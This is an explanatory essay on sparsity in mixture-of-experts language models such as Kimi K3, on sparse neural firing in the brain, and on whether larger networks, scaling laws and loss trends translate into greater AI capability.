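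K3 is a mixture-of-experts model whose parameters and layout Moonshot publishes. 刘 (2026), in *3万亿级参数规模，全球最大开源AI大模型上新*, describes the newer K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more computation spent on the later stages of training, so the layout below should apply to it too. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that anyone can now download and run K3.1 Pro.

### A token's path through Kimi K3

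K3 has 93 layers, and 92 of them contain experts. A token reaches each layer as a list of 7,168 numbers. *GC-MoE K3* (2026) sets out what happens next:

1. A small calculation called the router gives each of the layer's 896 experts a score between 0 and 1.
2. The router adds a correction to each score and picks the 16 experts with the highest totals.
3. The layer compresses the token to 3,584 numbers, and each chosen expert processes the compressed version separately.
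4. The layer averages the 16 results, giving more weight to experts with higher scores, and expands the average back to 7,168 numbers.
5. It adds the output of two shared experts, which process every token.

The next layer then makes a new choice from its own 896 experts.

The correction in step 2 spreads tokens more evenly across the experts. Without it, a few experts that by chance did well early in training would get more tokens, learn more from them and be chosen even more often, while the others learned almost nothing. The chips holding the most-used experts would also be overloaded while the rest sat idle. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) describe the usual remedy, which is to add a penalty for uneven use to the prediction error during training. The drawback is that training then has a goal besides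 predicting text.

Adding a correction to the scores when choosing experts, but not when weighting their results, mostly avoids this. Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, and uses two of them. The second expert has been getting too many tokens and the third too few, so their corrections are −0.1 and +0.1. The corrected scores are 0.9, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2, so the router picks the first and third experts. It weights their results by the original scores, 0.9 and 0.5, which gives 64 and 36 percent.

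DeepSeek-V3 (2024) moved each correction up or down by a fixed step during training. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* explains that K3 instead calculates the corrections directly from the distribution of scores, because penalties become very hard to tune with 896 experts.

The published dimensions also show where the parameters are. Each expert has three tables of 3,584 by 3,072 numbers, or about 33 million parameters, so the experts that the router chooses from contain

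$$92 \times 896 \times 33\ \text{million} \approx 2.72\ \text{trillion}$$

parameters, 98 percent of the network. A token uses 16 experts per layer, which comes to 49 billion parameters. The other 55 billion active parameters are the same for every token. They include the shared experts and the parts that bring in information from earlier tokens. So more than half of what K3 uses for a token doesn't depend on the router at all.

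### The active share since 2023

The table shows how the active share has changed. Figures for the two Mixtral models, from the French company Mistral, come from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) for the smaller model and *MoRE* (2026) for the larger. *Kimi K2* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) are the developers' own reports.

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
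|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2023 | 47 billion | 13 billion | 28% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 2024 | 141 billion | 39 billion | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |

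The share fell to about a ninth of its starting value by 2025 and has since stopped falling. The share of experts in use kept falling at Moonshot, from 8 of 384 in K2 (2.1 percent) to 16 of 896 in K3 (1.8 percent). K3's overall share is higher than K2's because Moonshot enlarged the part that every token uses, from about 11 billion parameters to 55 billion by the same calculation as above.

### How sparse should a network be?

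Engineers call a network sparse if it uses a small share of its parameters for each token, and dense if it uses all of them. *Parameters vs FLOPs*, a 2025 Apple study by Abnar, Shah and colleagues, held training computation fixed and varied the total number of parameters and the share left inactive. The error in predicting text kept falling as the networks got sparser. The best sparse networks had more parameters in total but fewer active ones. Because the computation needed for each token depends on the active parameters, these networks could train on more text with the same total computation.

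The result changed when the team also held the total size fixed. Making the network sparser then only reduced the computation per token, and beyond a certain point the error rose again. The best share of the network to leave inactive was higher for larger networks and lower for larger training budgets.

In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models to derive a formula for how much computation sparsity saves. They tested it by training a sparse network with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, and a dense one with 6.1 billion, both on a trillion tokens. The sparse network did slightly better with less than a seventh of the computation, though it needed almost three times as much memory for its parameters. The savings were larger when a smaller share of the network was active and when more computation went into training. Ant Group,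 the team's company, used the formula to design its Ling 2.0 models, which have an activation ratio of 3.5 percent (*Every Activation Boosted*, 2025).

There is less evidence for the rules the team used to choose training settings. *Ling 2.0 and MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) objects that the team checked them at only one training budget. The check also covered only networks that use between 4.7 and 10.9 percent of their experts, and both Kimi models use a smaller share.

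A network with lower prediction error can still be worse at some tasks. Nakamura and colleagues trained networks with 8 to 256 experts per layer on the same 125 billion tokens. As they added experts, prediction error fell and the networks answered more trivia questions correctly. Scores on school mathematics problems rose at first, then fell while prediction error was still improving. Among networks with many active parameters, the denser ones did better at mathematics. Neither reinforcement learning nor extra computation at answer time removed the difference.

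Part of the trouble may have been too little training text for so many parameters. Mathematics scores peaked at around 20 tokens per parameter, counting all parameters, not just the active ones. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, about 21 per parameter, and Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion, about 15 per parameter. If the small experiments carry over to this scale, V4-Pro is close to the best ratio for reasoning. DeepSeek's comparison of its two models also fits the pattern. V4-Flash, with less than a fifth of the parameters, recalls fewer facts than V4-Pro but does about as well on reasoning when allowed more thinking tokens, though it still falls behind on the hardest agent tasks.

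All of these studies measure computation by the amount of arithmetic, but developers pay for chips by the hour. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) compared the two measures in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, a study from Amazon. By arithmetic alone, sparser networks were better throughout the range they studied, up to 98.5 percent inactive. But using a model of a 512-GPU cluster, they estimated that the sparsest network would take 1.7 times as long per useful operation as the densest, because small experts keep chips less busy and tokens have to travel between chips. With a fixed number of chips and days, the best inactive share was between about 91.5 and 96.3 percent.

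That corresponds to an active share of 3.7 to 8.5 percent. K3 is at the lower end, and V4-Pro is slightly below it. The range applies to Amazon's servers, which connect only eight GPUs at full speed, so a rack that connects 72 might favor sparser networks. Most of the evidence also comes from calculations. When Sarkar and colleagues trained four of the designs, the order of chip efficiency matched their prediction, but the two sparsest designs had nearly the same error.

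### What idle experts cost

An expert that a token doesn't use still has to be in memory, because the next token may need it. 腾讯科技's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* calculates that K3's parameters take up 5.56 terabytes at 16 bits each. Moonshot stores most of them in 4 bits, which reduces the total to about 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of five Rubin GPUs. A dense network with 104 billion parameters would do about as much arithmetic per token and fit in a fifth of one GPU's memory.

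Sparsity also makes batching save less, because each conversation in K3 needs its own 16 experts in every layer. If the choices are independent and evenly spread, the share of experts that n conversations need at one moment is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{16}{896}\right)^n$$

| Conversations at once | Experts in use | Data read per step | Data read per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 52 GB | 52 GB |
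| 10 | 16% | 250 GB | 25 GB |
| 100 | 84% | 1,170 GB | 12 GB |
| 1,000 | 100% | 1,390 GB | 1.4 GB |

With 100 conversations, the dense network would read only about 0.5 GB per token. On average, each of K3's experts gets one token in 56, so keeping the arithmetic circuits busy would take 5,600 to 8,400 simultaneous users, instead of the 100 to 150 that Wing VC's figures give for a dense network. A company with millions of customers can have that many users at once, but a hospital running its own copy can't.

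Because tokens must also move between chips in every layer, Kimi (2026) recommends running K3 on at least 64 accelerators with fast links. Even so, Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens, a tenth of what OpenAI charged for GPT-4.5. Sparsity has made a very large network affordable to serve if many people use it.

### How many neurons can fire at once?

A neuron sends a signal, or spike, by letting charged atoms flow through its membrane. It then has to pump them back, which takes ATP, the molecule cells use as fuel. Each spike also sets off currents at the synapses it reaches, and the receiving neurons have to use ATP to reverse those too.

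In 2001 David Attwell and Simon Laughlin added up these uses of energy for a rat's cortex, assuming that each neuron fires four times a second. According to *Synapses*, they estimated that 47 percent of the energy goes to spikes, 34 percent to currents in the receiving neurons, 13 percent to keeping cells ready to fire and 6 percent to other work at the synapses. They concluded that an energy-efficient cortex would have at most 15 percent of its neurons active at once.

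Peter Lennie applied the same approach to the human cortex in 2003 and got a much lower figure, possibly less than 1 percent. *Sensory Adaptation in the Whisker-Mediated Tactile System* cites his estimate of 2.4 billion ATP molecules per spike and puts signaling at 52 percent of the cortex's energy use. A rough calculation shows how such a low share can follow. If the cortex gets half of the brain's 20 watts, it can make about 6.4 × 10¹⁹ ATP molecules a second. Spread over 16 billion cortical neurons, the part for signaling pays for

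$$\frac{0.52 \times 6.4 \times 10^{19}}{1.6 \times 10^{10} \times 2.4 \times 10^{9}} \approx 0.9\ \text{spikes per second}$$

per neuron on average. A strongly active neuron may fire 50 to 100 times a second, so the budget covers only 1 or 2 percent of neurons doing that at once. If all of them fired 50 times a second, the cortex would need about 300 watts, three times what the whole resting body uses.

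Later measurements have changed estimates of how much energy a spike uses. Attwell and Laughlin assumed, based on squid, that four times the minimum amount of sodium enters the cell. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* reports that only 25 percent more than the minimum enters. Correcting this figure and leaving the rest of their estimate unchanged reduces the total energy per spike by more than a third. But Karbowski points out that the early calculations also assumed too little signaling at synapses, which makes the true energy use higher. One revised estimate, in *The Energy Homeostasis Principle*, attributes 22 percent of the energy to spikes, 20 percent to keeping neurons ready and about 50 percent to currents in the receiving neurons. The limit could therefore be a few percent instead of 1 percent, but it's hard to see how it could be near 100 percent.

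### Sparse codes may be useful anyway

Sparse firing in the cortex may protect memories as well as save energy. If every memory used half of the neurons, any two memories would share many of them, and learning one could damage the other. If each used only 1 percent, two unrelated memories would share about one neuron in 10,000.

In 2014, Andrew Lin and colleagues directly tested the benefit of sparse firing in fruit flies. Only a small share of the cells in a fly's memory center respond to any given smell, because another neuron suppresses the rest. When the researchers blocked that neuron, more cells responded, and the flies could no longer learn to tell similar smells apart, though they could still distinguish very different ones. So sparse firing helps flies learn to distinguish similar smells, apart from any energy it saves.

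The two explanations also overlap. In 1996 William Levy and Robert Baxter asked what share of active neurons carries the most information for the energy used. If almost all neurons are silent, the pattern says little, but if half are active, it costs too much. When an active neuron uses r times as much energy as a silent one, the best active share p satisfies

$$p = (1-p)^r$$

If a firing neuron uses 10 times as much energy as a silent one, the best share of neurons to have firing is 17 percent. If it uses 100 times as much, the best share is 3.3 percent. *The Relationship between Sparseness and Energy Consumption of Neural Networks* adds that a silent neuron's energy use should include that of the support cells around it. *The restless brain* gives estimates of up to 80 percent for signaling's share of the energy, which leaves between a fifth and a half for upkeep. With Lennie's figure for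 the energy per spike, a neuron firing 50 to 100 times a second then uses roughly 60 to 300 times as much energy as a silent one, so the best share is between about 1.4 and 5 percent.

This is close to the largest share of neurons that the cortex has the energy to keep active, so counting active neurons can't show whether the cortex fires sparsely because it lacks the energy to do more or because sparse firing is a good way to use energy.

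### Modules without a designer

Penalizing connections can also lead a network to divide into parts. In 2013 Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson simulated the evolution of small networks that took eight pixels as input and had to detect whether certain patterns appeared on both the left and the right. The networks became tangled when selection rewarded only correct answers, but became modular when it also penalized connections. Many of the modular networks processed the two sides separately before combining the results. They also adapted faster when the task changed.

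Jascha Achterberg and colleagues found something similar in 2023 in networks that learned by training instead of evolving. They placed 100 artificial neurons in an imaginary three-dimensional space and penalized strong connections over long distances. The networks learned to remember a goal and choose a move toward it. They also developed modules, with mostly short connections and a few long ones, and neurons with similar functions ended up near each other, as they do in brains.

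These networks were tiny and their tasks were simple, so the experiments show only that a penalty on wiring is enough to produce modules, not that it produced the ones in our brains. K3's modules did not emerge from such a penalty, because its designers divided each layer into 896 equal parts before training began.

DeepSeek once used a constraint somewhat like the brain's limits on wiring. V3 limited how many servers a token's experts could be on, so the best combination of experts was sometimes unavailable because they were on too many servers. V4 drops this limit, and DeepSeek's engineers redesigned how the work is divided among chips to keep training efficient without it.

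### Do experts specialize as brain areas do?

Mistral found no obvious division by topic among the experts in Mixtral 8x7B, although the name "expert" suggests one. The router's choices were more closely related to the form of the text, such as the indentation in a computer program. OLMoE, an open model from 2024 with 64 smaller experts per layer, did have some experts that the router chose more often for scientific papers or program code. The difference may be that smaller experts can specialize more.

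In the first few layers of DeepSeek-V4, a fixed formula, rather than a learned one, assigns experts to each token based only on the token itself. "Bank" goes to the same experts in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans, so these experts can specialize in particular tokens but not in subjects.

Balancing the load also works against specialization by subject. DeepSeek adds a slight penalty when a single text uses its experts very unevenly, which discourages the network from sending a whole chemistry paper to a few chemistry experts. Brains don't seem to need such a rule. When a person looks at something, the visual areas work harder and receive extra blood. Brain areas also have different inputs, since the eyes connect to one part of the cortex and the ears to another, whereas all the experts in a layer receive the same kind of input. Brain areas are distinct enough that a stroke can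 take away a person's speech and leave their eyesight intact. Experts are much less distinct, so they resemble brain areas mainly in being parts of a larger network.

### The same solution to the same problem?

In both systems, using a unit takes far more resources than keeping it idle, so it makes sense to have a lot of capacity and use a little of it at a time. By Karbowski's figures, about a fifth of the cortex's energy goes to upkeep. A cortex with twice as many neurons but the same total number of spikes would therefore need only about 20 percent more energy, not counting the energy needed to grow the extra neurons. Doubling the number of experts in K3 would hardly change the arithmetic per token, but holding the network would take ten GPUs instead of five.

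The evidence for convergence is weaker than it looks, because mixture-of-experts networks were not originally designed to save computation. Robert Jacobs and colleagues proposed them in 1991 partly to stop different tasks from interfering with each other during learning, which is closer to the argument about memories that share neurons. Noam Shazeer and colleagues brought the idea to large language models in 2017 as a way to add parameters without adding much computation. Developers have since chosen the share of active parameters with training and serving costs in mind, which probably explains why it fell from 28 percent to about 3. The resemblance to the cortex's few percent may be a coincidence, since the cortex's figure is the share of neurons active at a given moment rather than the share of parameters used per token.

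The limit is also much less strict for a machine. Moonshot more than tripled the number of parameters used per token between K2 and K3 by paying for the extra computation. A cortex that tripled its firing would continuously need two to two and a half times as much energy.

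## Whether a larger mind would be a more capable one

Even if nothing stopped a network from growing, the escape argument would hold only if a much larger network were also much more capable. Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* argues that machines have less to gain than they seem to.

Cannell asks how far the brain is from the best that physics allows. If the brain used a million times more energy than it needed, engineers who matched it would still have perhaps two decades of improvement ahead. If it's already close to the limit, matching it would use up most of the room for improvement, and machines would probably pull ahead of us slowly.

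### A thousand minds at the speed of one

The essay estimates the minimum energy the brain needs for its work. Sending a bit along a wire takes some minimum energy per nanometer. If the brain's fibers each carry about 10 bits a second, together they need about 1 watt. The synapses would need another 0.1 to 1 watt if each one does something like an 8-bit multiplication. Cannell takes the brain's actual power to be about 10 watts and concludes that a brain of this size is within roughly a factor of ten of the limit.

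Brains are much slower than chips, but Cannell thinks the slowness is a worthwhile tradeoff. A machine built like a brain would use 10 watts at a thousand steps a second, about the fastest a neuron can fire. Energy use rises in proportion to speed, so the same machine would use 10 megawatts at a billion steps a second, about the rate at which a chip switches. With a fixed amount of power, a designer can have a huge memory that works slowly or a small one that works fast. Cannell argues that a learner does better with the huge one because it has to store what it has experienced.

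One GPU from 2021 could do about as much arithmetic per second as a brain, but it had less than a thousandth of the memory needed for a brain-sized network. A developer would have needed about a thousand GPUs to hold one such network. Together, they could have done the arithmetic for a thousand minds that shared the same parameters, much as a hundred users can share one copy of a chatbot. But according to Cannell, they could not have run a single mind a thousand times faster.

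The result is similar with newer chips. About 440 H200s would hold 10¹⁴ synapses at 5 bits each. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, so 440 of them could perform as many operations per second as almost 900 brains, using Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per brain.

The claim about speed is only partly right. An H200 takes 0.029 seconds to read its whole memory, so a conventional network spread over 440 of them could take about 32 steps a second. With ten times as many chips, each would hold a tenth of the network and read it in a tenth of the time, but the exchanges between chips wouldn't get any faster. If the network has 80 layers and needs 160 exchanges per step, at 10 microseconds each, the exchanges add 1.6 milliseconds to every step, however many chips are used.

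| H200 chips | Time per step | Speed, compared with 440 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 440 | 31 milliseconds | 1 |
| 4,400 | 4.5 milliseconds | 7 |
| 44,000 | 1.9 milliseconds | 16 |
| 440,000 | 1.6 milliseconds | 19 |

Real speeds would be lower, because 10 microseconds is the time for eight GPUs in one server. A developer can therefore gain some speed, but far less than a thousandfold increase.

It's also unclear what "brain speed" means for a machine that doesn't work like a brain. A language model generates one token per step, so at 32 steps a second it would produce about 24 words a second, roughly ten times as fast as a person talks.

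### Efficient hardware and everything else

The essay says it doesn't directly address software, which critics think matters most. A system with excellent hardware can still perform poorly if its software is bad. One critic pointed out that the staff of a rocket company burn about as many calories as the same number of ninth-graders, so energy use is a very poor guide to what a group of brains can do.

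Cannell replied that the staff and the pupils differ mainly in knowledge and training. He also thinks evolution probably gave the brain good learning methods, since it made the brain's hardware so efficient, though he admits this argument is weaker than the one about energy. But evolution rewarded surviving offspring, so the learning methods it produced may not be especially good for mathematics.

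A developer can change a network's design, size and training goals without building new chips, while a person cannot redesign the brain they were born with.

Machines can also use more energy than brains. A brain that uses 20 watts for 2,000 working hours a year needs 40 kilowatt-hours, which would cost $4 at an assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A machine that needed a thousand times as much energy for the same work would cost $4,000 a year in electricity, far less than most salaries. At 10,000 times as much, it would cost $40,000, and Cannell's reply that a very inefficient machine couldn't compete with people starts to apply.

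Cannell grants that a few larger-than-human minds could have a strong advantage over many human-sized ones, provided they also learned from more experience than a person gets. This fits his view that a human lifetime supplies too little data for the brain we already have.

### Elephants, pilot whales and people

By Cannell's figures, an elephant has about 250 billion neurons, three times as many as a person. Only about 6 billion of them are in the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in reasoning, compared with about 20 billion in ours. But long-finned pilot whales have about 37 billion there. Some animal has more neurons than we do by either count, yet none of these animals has developed science. *Compute and size limits on AI are the actual danger* similarly observes that apes seem smarter than elephants, and dolphins smarter than blue whales.

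This shows that neurons alone aren't enough, though extra ones could still help. Whales have no hands and, as far as anyone knows, nothing like human language. Cannell suggests that language and culture made brain tissue unusually valuable to our ancestors, which would explain why our brains are several times larger than normal for our energy budget.

Among living people, those with larger brains tend to score slightly higher on intelligence tests. A 2022 meta-analysis by Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 86 studies with more than 26,000 participants. Most reasonable ways of combining them gave a correlation between brain volume and test scores in the mid-0.20s. At 0.25, volume statistically accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in scores. Someone whose brain is one standard deviation (roughly 10 percent) larger than average would be expected to score about 4 IQ points higher.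 Nobody's brain is close to ten times the usual size, so we can't learn from this evidence what such a brain could do.

### What ten times the computation buys

Developers can test larger networks directly. The table applies the scaling law to networks trained with 20 tokens per parameter. The constants come from *Chinchilla Scaling* and include 1.82 for E, the error that no amount of size or text removes. The last column converts the error into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the network gives to the correct next token.

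| Training FLOP | Parameters | Predicted error | Fall from the row above | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 91 billion | 1.962 | | 14.1% |
| 10²⁵ | 290 billion | 1.914 | 0.048 | 14.7% |
| 10²⁶ | 910 billion | 1.882 | 0.032 | 15.2% |
| 10²⁷ | 2.9 trillion | 1.861 | 0.021 | 15.5% |
| 10²⁸ | 9.1 trillion | 1.847 | 0.014 | 15.8% |

Ten thousand times as much computation raises the probability by less than two percentage points. Because of diminishing returns like these, Dettmers forecasts that scaling will soon stop being worthwhile.

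Most of the error is unavoidable, so the numbers look worse than they are. For example, no network can reliably predict which name a novelist will choose for a character. Each tenfold increase in computation removes about a third of the avoidable error.

A small average improvement can also come from large improvements on a few tokens. Going from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP lowers the error by 0.021 per token. That could mean that on one token in every hundred, the probability of the correct answer rises from 10 to 82 percent, while the probabilities for the other 99 stay the same. This matters a lot if that one token is the sign in an equation or the name of the right function.

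Long tasks magnify small differences in accuracy too. Suppose a program needs 200 correct steps in a row. If the model has a 1 percent chance of a mistake at each step, it gets all 200 right about 13 percent of the time. Halving that chance raises the figure to about 37 percent.

The scaling law doesn't predict which tokens will improve, so a developer can't use it to tell whether the next tenfold increase will bring better proofs or only better guesses about punctuation. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss (the model's prediction error).

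### OpenAI's loss record

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 base models it had trained since GPT-3.5. A base model is a network that has only learned to predict text. OpenAI tested all 13 on the same code from its own software, which it had kept out of their training data.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate a model's loss. The tester gives the model the words "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to the real next word, "chocolate". The loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so it is 0.69 for a probability of 50 percent and 2.30 for 10 percent. The model's score is the average loss over all the tokens.

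In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the post that accompanied the figures, Pachocki (2026) argues that most techniques in modern AI just harness an intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a network to predict or, equivalently, compress a very large body of text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to use loss as a shared measure for safety standards.

Cotra and Denain, in an analysis for the research organization METR, fitted two straight lines to the data and estimated that the trend broke in February 2026. Loss had been falling by 0.022 per year and then began falling by 0.156 per year, seven times as fast. The probability that OpenAI's base models assign to the correct token had been rising by about 2 percent per year and is now rising by about 17 percent per year.

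As Mowshowitz reads the chart, GPT-5.2 differed little from GPT-4 during the slow period, though it came out almost three years later. The exception was the very large GPT-4.5, which scored about the same as the much later GPT-5.5. Greater size evidently did lower the loss, but OpenAI's products improved in those years for other reasons.

The chart has some weaknesses. OpenAI changed how it cuts text into tokens after GPT-4, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the scores may not correct for this. OpenAI also admits that the held-out sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. Newer models train more heavily on code, which could inflate their scores on a test made of code. That concern is less serious because Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, ran a similar test on open models and found that scores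 on code, web text and other material were strongly correlated.

### How much of the fall comes from size?

OpenAI hasn't said how large these models are or how much computation each one took. Raschka would like the same chart plotted against training FLOP, which would help separate the effect of scale from that of better methods. Without it, the scaling law allows only a rough check.

| Change in training computation | Fall due to a larger network | Fall due to more text | Total |
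|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (a year's usual growth) | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.016 |
| 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ FLOP | 0.027 | 0.025 | 0.053 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP to an infinite network and infinite text | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.062 |

Even the last row is well below 0.156. If the law applied to OpenAI's test, growth in network size and training text couldn't explain the recent pace, and a hundredfold increase in computation would explain only a third of a year's fall. Half of that third would come from the larger network. But researchers fitted the law to general text and older methods, and the constants for OpenAI's code could be quite different.

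If gw is right that OpenAI was catching up after a two-year delay, scale played a larger part than a steady trend would suggest, because the company had unused computing power available once it solved its problems with base models. It may then have scaled up several times within a few months.

For more ordinary periods, we can compare growth in computation with growth in efficiency. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) studied over 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a given result halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent interval of around 5 to 14 months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with two other estimates, equivalent to halving times of 6 and 7.5 months.

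Halving every 8 months equals a 2.8-fold gain per year from better methods, while the computation used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year. On a logarithmic scale, which suits steady multiplication, computation accounts for about 60 percent of the combined growth and better methods for about 40 percent. Under the compute-optimal rule, half of the extra computation goes into a larger network, so network size accounts for about 30 percent. If methods improve 10-fold a year, as in Epoch AI's more recent guess, that share falls to about 20 percent.

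This division is not entirely clean, because many methods work better at larger scales. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture-of-experts design saves about a tenth of the computation in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but three-quarters of it in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Credit for the improvement is hard to divide between the design and the larger run, because neither would have achieved much alone.

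### From lower loss to greater ability

Models can become much more capable without a lower loss. Ivanov analyzed 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He fitted a formula to predict each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its base model's loss and its release date. Among models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of that improvement (52 percent, with an interval of 35 to 75) came from something other than lower loss.

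If half of recent progress comes from lower loss, and larger networks account for 20 to 30 percent of that half, then they account for only 10 to 15 percent of the total. This figure combines estimates from different models and periods, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. It also leaves out any extra benefit a larger network gets from reinforcement learning.

The recent fall in OpenAI's loss broke from its earlier trend, but two indexes of capability, including Epoch's, have not yet broken from theirs. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports on a note about this mismatch that METR published on 5 December. METR's researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which could explain the mismatch. They offer this only as a hypothesis, in a format that METR reviews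 less thoroughly than its usual research.

The achievements in mathematics are easier to see. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, came in November. An AI model also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about how fluids move, and gw infers from the labels on OpenAI's chart that it was GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model with the same base. If gw is right, one of the models with the lowest loss also produced one of the most impressive results.

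In the same month, Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six recent models on tasks from its own research. No model met Epoch's standard for its staff on any of the tasks. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. However, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center.

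GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent of Epoch's standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's general index. A single loss or benchmark score therefore doesn't measure everything that matters in office work.

A model that solves famous problems can still fail to write a good research note. Part of the reason is probably practice, which is easier to provide in mathematics because a program can check a proof. Nobody has a program that recognizes the most important finding in a dataset. A larger network might still get better at recognizing such findings by predicting text written by people who are good at it, but the evidence for rapid gains is much stronger on tasks where computers can check the work.

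### Copies, speed and longer reasoning

A developer with more chips doesn't have to build a larger network. The same chips can run more copies of an existing one.

Copies work best when people can divide a job and check the pieces. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose human proof takes up about 15,000 pages. Its staff directed dozens of agents, which completed the work in 24 days. Each agent could work on its own part of the proof, and a program could reject any step that didn't follow.

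Copies can also make separate attempts at one problem. If each has a 10 percent chance of success and their attempts are independent, 22 copies have a 90 percent chance that at least one succeeds. Real copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so they do worse than this calculation suggests. Someone still has to recognize the right answer, and extra copies don't help if the network can't solve the problem at all.

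Greater speed would let a single copy finish a job sooner even when each step depends on the last, in which case adding more copies doesn't help. By the estimate for H200s, though, going from 7 to 16 times the original speed takes ten times as many chips. That might be worth it for a company racing to fix a security flaw, but hardly for one sorting old invoices.

Longer reasoning has had a larger effect so far. Epoch AI compared four measures of capability and found that progress on three of them sped up at about the time developers introduced reasoning models, let them use more computation to answer and trained them with more reinforcement learning. Because these changes came within a few months of each other, it's hard to say how much each contributed. Progress didn't speed up on the fourth measure, which is based on a test called WeirdML V2. The test allows only five attempts at submitting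 working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such restricted conditions.

Size still matters despite these alternatives. Snell and colleagues found that extra training helped more than extra reasoning on the hardest problems. A developer can also combine the approaches by letting a larger network reason for longer and running as many copies of it as they would of a smaller one, though this costs more.

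### Do tight limits force better thinking?

*Compute and size limits on AI are the actual danger* reaches the opposite conclusion to the escape argument. It argues that intelligence consists mainly of finding abstractions, which compress many observations into a few general patterns, and that good abstractions are hard to find. An animal that can grow a larger brain will just store more patterns of the kind it already has, while one that can't has to find better patterns. On this view, the narrow pelvis helped make humans intelligent because it stopped our ancestors from solving problems simply by growing larger brains, as elephants did.

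According to the essay, language models have been growing "the elephant way" because developers can get past limits on computation by spending more. A strict legal limit could change that. The essay's example is SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. The essay argues that if the bill had become law, developers would have concentrated on getting more out of less computation, and might have found the abstractions that today's models lack.

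The essay calls its own account of the human brain a just-so story, and the biology is doubtful. The account depends on the pelvis having strictly limited brain size, which Hofman and Yudkowsky both doubt. Our ancestors' thinking also improved while their brains tripled in size. If tight limits produced abstraction, it's odd that so much of it appeared during a long period of growth.

Experiments with neural networks support a weaker version of this claim, that pressure toward simpler solutions helps. When Kim and colleagues trained networks on repeated text, a stronger penalty on large parameters kept the big networks from memorizing it. But the larger networks still did better than the smaller ones under that penalty. A developer can apply the penalty during training without limiting the size of the network.

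A strict limit on computation could also cause developers to miss good ideas. If a method saves little in small runs but a great deal in large ones, as in Davidson's example, a developer who can only do small runs may test it and reject it.
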